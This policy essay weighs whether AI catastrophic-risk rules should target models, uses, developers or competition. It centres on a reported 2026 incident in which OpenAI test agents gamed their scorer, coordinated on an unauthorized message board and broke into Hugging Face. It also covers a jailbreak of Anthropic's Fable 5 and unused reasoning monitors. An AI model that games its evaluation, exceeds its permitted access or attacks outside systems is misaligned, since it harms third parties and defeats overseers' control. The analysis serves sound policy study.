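# Should AI policy target the actors or the systems? Institutions, incentives and catastrophic risk

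## What it means to target an actor or a system

AI policy consists of the laws, standards and agreements that governments use to try to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it aims to prevent a catastrophe, and the people who work on that part disagree about what it should target. Some would set requirements for AI systems, such as which tests a model must pass before release. Others would set requirements for the organisations that build and use the systems, or would try to slow the competition between them. An *actor* is an organisation, such as a company, a military or a government agency, that develops, buys or deploys AI and that a rule can bind. A *system* is an AI model together with the software, tools and computing power it runs with.

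The distinction looks clean until something goes wrong, as it did in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began running several of its models through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws without help. Tens of thousands of agents took part. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Within days, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, an unrelated company that hosts AI models and datasets.

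OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they pooled their work on ways to fool the program that scored them, which led to the attack. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their assignment but went ahead anyway, while others declined. The effort gained them nothing because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and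 the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could redact any non-public information. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary under the same title that the agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own inquiry worked. METR stands by its findings but disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected judgment calls in the drafting. The independent evidence is therefore about what the agents did, while evidence about what the company did comes from OpenAI itself and from employees who talked to reporters.

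### Systems, company or circumstances

OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first seen the incident as a security problem, and only later as an intrusion driven by models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend.

On this reading, the systems failed because the agents were disposed to cheat and to keep going when they should have stopped. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An agent disposed to report a broken task and stop would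 have had little reason to access Hugging Face. If so, the remedy is mostly technical. OpenAI has started rewarding models for recognising impossible tasks and stopping safely, and a regulator who shared this view might require a developer to show that a model behaves this way before giving it powerful tools.

The same document supports a case against the company. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may slightly overstate how well the monitors would have worked, since the estimate uses the current version rather than July's. There is stronger evidence in OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a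 hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, which the company had left out. One of its teams had also seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing.

Someone who blames the actor will want to require the company to monitor internal tests as closely as public products, pass warnings upward, and let outsiders investigate. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has asked developers to log such incidents and look for the root causes of the worst ones.

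Months earlier, two employees had warned OpenAI executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. People familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that many evaluations ran quickly and at the same time, producing more data than staff could always follow, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Anthropic, a rival developer, has also reported agents that escaped their test environments in order to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

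If hurry is the cause, the remedy has to slow several companies together, because stricter rules for one company will do little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported his remark alongside a letter from more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) asking the US government to support an international effort to make such pacing possible.

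This last reading has the least evidence. The emails show a deadline but not that a competitor's schedule set it, and companies without close rivals rush things too. Similar incidents across companies are also ambiguous evidence, because developers that use similar training methods could produce models with similar dispositions even without a race.

Few people close to the matter hold only one of these views. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blamed both weak security and a training process that left the models inclined to such acts. He added that other AI companies were hardly better. Yang Liang (2026) reports his remarks in a Chinese-language summary of the Times story for DoNews. The disagreement is over which failure a government can most usefully address.

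### The possible targets

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the central debate in frontier AI policy as whether to regulate models or their uses, then argues for regulating large developers as organisations. Competition is a fourth possible target.

A policy aimed at the *model or system* addresses what the technology can do and tends to do. It might forbid releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, or require a developer to remove a dangerous ability through training.

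A policy aimed at *use* regulates what people do with a system. It might regulate using a language model to screen job applicants but not using the same model to draft letters. This approach fits the break-in badly, because no customer misused anything and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A use-based law would have covered the break-in only if it counted internal testing as a use.

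A policy that targets the *organisation* governs how a company or agency makes decisions: who can halt a test, whether employees can report a danger without losing their jobs, and whether the organisation pays for harm it causes. A standard economic reason for intervening is the *externality*, a cost that a decision imposes on people who didn't make it. For example, OpenAI decided how closely to watch its tests, but Hugging Face had to deal with the intruders. A developer that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend less on precautions than the total harm would justify.

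The last target is the *competition between organisations*. Competition can create *structural risk*, which comes from the pressures of actors' situations, without any one of them being malicious or careless. Suppose two developers would each prefer to spend three more months on testing, but each expects to lose its customers if the other releases first. Both may then release early. Replacing the managers of either company would not help much, since their successors would face the same choice. Changing the choice for both companies might help, for example through a common testing period with some way of checking that the other side keeps to it.

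### What triggers a rule and what the rule demands

Arguments about whether to target actors or systems often confuse who or what a rule covers with what the rule requires. The fact that determines whether a rule applies is the *regulatory trigger*. The terms model-based, use-based and entity-based regulation describe kinds of trigger, and each kind can be combined with almost any duty.

A common trigger is the *compute threshold*, a set amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the example of a 2025 US export framework that controlled the trained parameters of models whose development had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This threshold describes a model, but whoever wanted to export the parameters had to comply.

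Other laws also apply according to the kind of model someone has built, but place the duties on the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both took effect in 2026. A Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation notes that they put transparency and safety obligations on the developers of frontier models, who have to publish and report information to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) likewise treats thresholds as a way to decide which entities a policy covers, and it includes the number of users as a possible measure alongside computation. One of OpenAI's new internal rules also applies according to a model's capability. It requires staff to monitor every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, uses tools.

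A legislature could also do the reverse, with a law that covers every company spending more than a set sum on AI research and requires each one to test its models for particular dangers. The hypothetical rules below show the combinations.

| | The rule requires something of the model | The rule requires something of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **A feature of the model is the trigger** | Any model above a compute threshold must refuse to help with biological weapons | Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must protect employees who report dangers |
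| **A feature of the organisation is the trigger** | Every model from a company with very large research spending must pass a security test | A company with very large research spending must admit outside inspectors |

Even a strict duty does nothing about a model that the law's trigger leaves out. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that European rules may not cover it. The European Union's AI Act singles out "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", one of several legal labels for the most advanced models that *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares. Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that statutes should cover large developers is about triggers, so someone could accept it and still think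 that most of the resulting duties should concern the models.

### What counts as catastrophic

*Catastrophic risk* here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the California and New York laws require a large developer to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. In the incident Booth describes, AI agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and by Booth's account neither law required OpenAI to tell anyone.

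The right reporting threshold depends on the law's purpose. A high threshold spares companies from reporting every malfunction and keeps officials focused on the worst cases. But a minor incident can show how a much worse one would unfold, and Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have had far worse results. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on AI law, told Booth that only the most serious incidents would reach the authorities. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure of this incident, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

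Loss of control is harder to express as a number. In July OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for days but could still end the episode by shutting down their runs. In a catastrophic loss of control, nobody can shut the agents down, and a count of deaths or dollars may reflect the problem only when it is too late to respond.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement about targets is over a few questions of fact. One is whether competition leads developers to take risks they would otherwise refuse, or whether they mostly misjudge the risks, as they might even without rivals. Another is whether the prospect of lawsuits and inspections makes a company take more care or just teaches it to produce the right paperwork. A third is whether anything comparable to court-ordered payments and inspections of records would bind a military, whose rivals are other states and whose work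 is secret.

Rules for a few large developers make most sense while only a few can build dangerous systems. OpenAI expects that many other models, including models that anyone can download and run, will soon match the abilities its agents showed. It is unclear how long dangerous capabilities will stay with organisations that a regulator can find.

OpenAI had a working monitor but did not switch it on, which suggests that safety tools do little good in an organisation without enough incentive to use them. Yet an anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". If that is right, a company could have every incentive to contain its systems and still not know how. Stronger incentives might lead it to find out, or they might only lead it to record its failures more carefully.

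## The case for targeting the system

A dangerous pathogen calls for the same laboratory precautions whether a university or a drug company holds it. The legal case for targeting AI systems applies the same reasoning to models. If a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, it is dangerous whoever owns it, so the rules should depend on the model and not its owner. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal policy, would have government agencies sort AI into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

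Any policy that targets systems needs a way to identify the dangerous models. Legislators have mostly done this by measuring the computation used to train them. The US government has recently tried testing what the finished model can do.

### How a compute threshold works

Each FLOP is one addition, multiplication or similar step, and training a language model consists mostly of such steps. The model holds billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and reads text in pieces called tokens, each somewhat shorter than a word. For every token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to find out how to adjust each parameter so that the prediction improves. That comes to six operations per parameter per token:

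training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A leading AI chip of that time could perform perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so 10,000 chips would have taken about a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and nearly ten months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

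Regulators care about this number because it has tracked what models can do. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N<sup>0.34</sup> + B/D<sup>0.28</sup>

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. If a developer uses ten times as much computation and raises N and D by the same factor, the last two terms shrink by about 30 percent. Lower prediction error has generally come with better coding, reasoning and factual recall. But the formula doesn't predict when a particular skill will appear, which is what a regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know.

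Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two Washington think tanks held in 2023, also gave practical reasons for basing thresholds on training computation. Officials can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. Training at the frontier costs so much that a high threshold exempts small developers. A developer can also calculate the figure before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. But they doubted that computation would be enough by itself over the longer term, since new methods may need less of it and developers may find creative ways to count it.

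### Why 10<sup>25</sup> in Europe and 10<sup>26</sup> in the United States

Both figures date from 2023, when outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. European lawmakers wanted their rules to cover the strongest models already on the market, so they set their threshold just below the GPT-4 estimate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about five times that estimate, which in effect meant the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York kept the same threshold in their own laws.

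No one had found that models become dangerous at either figure. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialised model might be dangerous in a way that a much larger chatbot isn't.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. Once a model is classified this way, its developer must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the systemic risks, report serious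 incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as computation gets cheaper. Toner and Fist distinguished two meanings of "frontier" models: those that push past what AI could do before, and those above some set level of danger. The European threshold began by capturing the first kind and has drifted towards the second. Someone who thinks danger is a property of the model should welcome that, since a model that could help with a bioweapon in 2024 can still do so after better ones appear. But if the worry is what new models might unexpectedly do, a regulator will spend a growing share of its time on models it already understands. Under the Act, the Commission can move the threshold and is expected to do so as the technology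 changes.

### Capability triggers and tests before release

A capability trigger is based on what a model can do, rather than on the proxy. Testers give the model a dangerous task in a controlled setting, such as breaking into a mock company network, and rules apply if it succeeds often enough. In 2023 Toner and Fist thought it was too early to write such tests into law, because there was no agreement on which ones to run. They suggested that developers first report their own tests to the government.

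By June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had told officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order describes this process as voluntary and rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

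Secret tests are harder to cheat on, but they leave a company unsure whether its model is covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computation or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. Compute thresholds would then have a narrower and more defensible use, as a first filter for deciding which models deserve an expensive test.

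Voluntary testing also does not settle what happens when a model fails. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, argues that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards that include testing before public release, safeguards for any dangerous abilities the tests find, and a defined procedure for blocking or pausing the worst cases.

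All of these proposals depend on the test measuring what it is meant to measure. A success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw it out. Models may also try to cheat, as OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face did when they spent their effort on fooling the program that scored them. A test before release is least reliable for a model that works out how it is scored and has some incentive to influence the score.

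### The June 2026 restrictions

Ten days after signing the order, the Trump administration showed how model-by-model control works in practice. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer networks could use it.

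On 12 June the US government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

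The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who had read an analysis of Amazon's work, also found no risk that other public models didn't also pose.

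On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, while Fable, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

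At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 approved customers instead of the public. The company said at the time that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

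Supporters of rules for systems can take some encouragement from what happened in June. An order about a named model took effect within hours and led to a stronger safeguard within three weeks, without anyone having to reform Anthropic first.

But the episode also makes it harder to say that the danger lies in the model. Fable and Mythos had the same underlying model and differed in their safeguards and in who was allowed to use them. The danger of a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, also depends on what else is available. If a weaker public model can write the same exploit, blocking Fable protects hardly anyone. Anthropic and several other companies have started drafting a severity scale that takes this into account. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and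 how easily someone could find it. A regulator would need a similar standard, and in June the government had no public standard of any kind.

Control over release also doesn't address what happens before release. On 8 July, the day of the report that GPT-5.6 could launch, OpenAI began the tests in which agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. The review concerned what customers might do with a model, but the intrusion came from OpenAI's own testing. An advocate of rules for systems could answer that models should be tested earlier, before a developer gives them powerful tools internally. That is a reasonable fix, but officials would then need to know what happens inside the company, which is much of what advocates of regulating organisations want.

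### How the practice stands now

The export controls on Anthropic's models no longer apply. Anthropic still limits the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes this as the company's own verification programme.

The government has only the voluntary review left, which officials finalised in August but did not publish. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would leave out cheaper models that anyone can download. OpenAI put its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, through the review before releasing it in September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the European Commission can use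 its evaluation powers only once a model is on the market. Neither the United States nor the European Union therefore requires a government test before release.

In mid-October the US framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner, who also wrote the article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name, since a company that declines the review knows what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The legal footing is also weak. An analysis of the order in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system unless Congress passed a law or the president could point to an existing one.

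Most of these critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a model. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, and Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. The critics object to discretion, because officials who decide case by case and in secret can favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the June directive arrived. A published capability standard would reduce officials' discretion, so the best response to the directive may be a more explicit rule about systems.

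### If nobody can align very capable AI

The technical argument for targeting systems starts from the problem of alignment. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system pursue what people intend, then a company with honest managers, protected whistleblowers and plenty of insurance will lose control of one just as a reckless company would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the strongest version of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the model has. Rewarding a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the model acquires the intended aim. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar provided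 energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that provide none. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful could acquire drives that produce helpful behaviour during training but different behaviour once the model has more options.

Proponents of targeting the system argue that a system far more capable than humans would have reason to gather resources and prevent interference, whatever its drives were, and that it would succeed. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to do this. Their methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody could try again after a failure.

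Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no company should build such a system, however well governed. They want an international ban, backed by monitoring of AI chips, and suggest that it should be illegal to run even nine of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Europe also uses a compute threshold, but to determine who must take precautions, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares propose theirs because they think no precautions would be enough.

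The claim that good governance makes no difference holds only for a developer that builds the system. A developer governed well enough to recognise the danger could decline to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that one refusal achieves little while others continue, which is why they want a ban that covers everyone.

### If alignment is difficult but achievable

Other researchers agree that alignment matters most but expect to make progress on it. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, argued in 2022 that people only need to align a system about as good as a human researcher, well enough to trust it with alignment research. That system could then help align its successors, including superhuman ones. He also argued that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so people could supervise work they couldn't have done themselves. Nora Belrose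 and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that developers have far more control over an AI system than anyone has over another person, because they can inspect and change every number inside it and run it through as many situations as they like.

These researchers put technical work first because its results spread. Once someone finds a good method, careful companies, badly run companies and militaries beyond the reach of any court can all use it.

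Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of solving alignment would already be dangerous, and that humans who don't understand the problem can't tell a correct solution from a persuasive one. The disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence for each side but doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's training had reinforced cheating, which fits the claim that training doesn't reliably produce the intended aims. But the company could trace the behaviour to its training and start rewarding something better, much as Leike's approach requires. People could still switch off the agents involved, and no experiment has safely reproduced the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which people can't.

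### Will developers use the techniques?

A safety technique protects people only if developers use it, and OpenAI left its monitors off in July. People who want to change incentives can reasonably doubt that another technique would have helped.

Researchers who put alignment first answer that a company's willingness to build safe systems depends largely on the *alignment tax*, the extra money, delay and lost performance that safety requires. Paul Christiano, an early alignment researcher at OpenAI, helped to popularise the term. Technical work can lower the tax until even a company in a hurry will accept it. This has happened at least once, with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which Christiano and others developed. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Nearly every large developer adopted the method within a few years,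 without any law requiring it.

They adopted it because it made better products, but not every safety technique will. A monitor that halts a test, or a classifier that refuses honest programmers, makes a product slower or more annoying. A rule about systems can get such safeguards adopted when the market won't. In June Anthropic accepted a classifier that it knew would irritate customers, because its most advanced public model was off the market. The company wasn't reluctant to work on safety, and had spent months strengthening Fable's safeguards before anyone compelled it to. But the pressure led it to block a technique that it considered harmless. Incentives can get a safeguard built quickly, but deciding which safeguards are worth building takes technical judgment.

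The adoption objection is strong against the more hopeful researchers, because their plan depends on companies slowing down to check the work of AI researchers when speed is most valuable. It does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think no adequate technique exists.

### Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, argues that alignment work can make the overall danger worse. He argues that very capable AI would make dangerous technologies much easier to create, even when it does exactly what its user wants, and he doesn't think the main threat is an AI escaping control. His example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola.

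Nielsen argues that even a properly aligned model's refusals are a fragile safeguard. Understanding nature as deeply as possible is a clear goal with an objective measure of success, but people will always disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous to share. Some militaries, open-source groups and idealists will want a model without the restrictions, which can be cheap to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, in which a few hundred dollars of further training made a downloadable model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Alignment methods also help companies make AI that people want to buy, and the revenue pays for more capable AI.

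Learning from human feedback is the best evidence for that last step. When OpenAI tested the method in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A technique for making models follow people's intentions had made them more useful than a hundredfold increase in size did, and ChatGPT followed within the year. Christiano has replied that others would soon have found the method anyway, so it sped up AI development only modestly, and that later safety research needed it. His first point is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the method.

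Together, Nielsen's objection and the one about adoption create a dilemma for alignment researchers. The methods that companies adopt unprompted tend to be the ones that make AI more useful and so speed up its development, while methods that don't speed it up are more likely to go unused. There are some exceptions, such as a tool that detects deception in a model or a monitor that stops an agent from attacking another company. These add little to what the model can do but could still save its developer from a costly accident. Nielsen's argument is much weaker against such work than against training methods that improve the product.

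Defenders of alignment work also dispute his picture of the threat. They point out that an AI system could do enormous harm without inventing a new weapon if people had put it in charge of enough machines and infrastructure. They add that developers could align a system to a principle instead of to its user, for instance by teaching it not to develop technologies that institutions can't yet handle. And since companies and governments are racing to build very capable AI anyway, giving up alignment research might only mean that they build it without that research.

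That last reply is strong if the race can't be slowed. But Nielsen's point about refusals also applies to the proposal to align AI to a principle. It protects people only from systems whose developers adopt the principle, and somebody else can train a system without it. To prevent that, governments would have to control who can train such systems. Nielsen would put more effort into institutions, norms, laws and education.

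## The case for regulating the developer as an organisation

A government that wants a say in who trains powerful AI systems has to deal with the organisations that train them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, make the fullest argument for writing the law around those organisations from the start. Ball co-wrote their paper before joining the White House science office. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists him as now working at OpenAI, which any such law would cover.

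Their claim is about what should trigger regulation, so it leaves open what duties a regulated developer would have. These could include publishing safety information, appointing a chief risk officer, or even undergoing inspections as intensive as those at a nuclear plant. Their argument begins with the weaknesses of the alternatives.

### What a compute threshold misses

Their example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a later amendment limited this to models whose training computation cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit plans to test for and prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have owed a duty of reasonable care, and the state's attorney general could have sued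 them for harm caused by a breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In the same month, OpenAI released the first of its o1 models. It had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to reason at length before answering. Such a model tends to do better the longer it works on a question. Part of its ability therefore comes from *inference compute*, the computation it uses while answering, which a threshold on training computation does not count.

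The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and at coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks. Yet its training compute was almost certainly well below the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold, even counting reinforcement learning. A Microsoft paper put it at about 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the figure could be wrong. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold, more than ten times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Within months OpenAI released o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding.

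Measuring training computation has also become harder. When governments first wrote compute thresholds, developers spent roughly 99 percent of a model's training computation on learning to predict text. By 2025 industry observers thought that later stages, including reinforcement learning, took 10 to 20 percent. A regulator now has to decide whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a run that crashed and had to restart. If a covered model discovers a much cheaper way to train AI, someone must also decide whether the law covers models trained that way. These questions can be answered, but a company near the threshold will favour answers that keep it below, and states may answer them differently.

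Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in 2024, reply that they proposed them only as an inexpensive first filter, and that regulators should use other evidence to decide what happens to the models it picks out. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to be ready to change what they measure as well as the cutoff.

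Using a fixed threshold as a first filter addresses the complaint that it catches too many models, because a regulator can look briefly at a harmless model and let it go. It does not help with a model like o1-mini, which the filter misses and nobody then examines more closely. Officials could lower the threshold until it caught small reasoning models, but it would then also catch a great many ordinary ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today. The remaining disagreement is therefore about a large developer's smaller models, and about its other activities that a rule for its biggest model doesn't cover.

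### Rules that reward not looking

If a law dropped the proxy and applied directly to any model that shows a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving its users, developers would have a reason not to test for that tendency. They are usually the first to find out about it, and a company that never ran the test would stay outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse because the public relies heavily on developers for knowledge of these risks. They add that a model may become dangerous while it is still in training, when its abilities are hardest to measure.

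The objection is strongest when developers test their own models. It has less force when the government designs the test and sets the passing score, as US officials now do for cyberattacks. Even then, officials can test only the models they know about, and a developer may keep its most capable one for internal use.

Regulating the organisation changes this incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer might have to disclose regularly any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and the tests it used to look for them. A company that hadn't looked would have to admit it, and would gain nothing from its ignorance because the law would cover it anyway. Technical safety research would then help the company meet its obligations, whereas under a capability trigger it could create them.

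Regular disclosure also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain their models, combine them and give them new tools. If each new model triggers a disclosure, the law has to define "new model" so that it includes important changes and excludes trivial ones, and nobody knows in advance which changes will be important.

### Dangers that are not in any model

Some dangers arise from how an AI developer is run, and no test of its models would reveal them. The developer might discover a far better way to train AI but guard it carelessly, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur who disables its internal safety systems, or its managers might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop risky projects.

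Other dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Together, the two could pose serious risks that neither poses alone. Similarly, a hundred small models working together may be more dangerous than one large model, even though none of them comes near a compute threshold.

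The Hugging Face break-in, a year after the paper came out, fits this part of its argument well because it involved both cooperating agents and unused monitors. But the agents' readiness to cheat was a property of the models, and even a well-run company could have trained it into them without noticing. The incident is good evidence that rules about models alone are too narrow, but it gives less support to the paper's further suggestion that it is often unhelpful to describe safety as a property of a model at all.

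### Burdens on users

Use-based regulation would avoid some of these problems. A rule about trading, for instance, could apply to a company that let an AI system trade on financial markets, whatever model the company used. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that users can't do much about the worst dangers. A model's tendency to deceive develops during training, and the customer who later encounters it may be the victim.

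They also argue that use-based rules can burden far more people than rules for developers do. Their example is HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and most business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other important services. It defined a decision so broadly that it might have covered every small choice leading up to the final one. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

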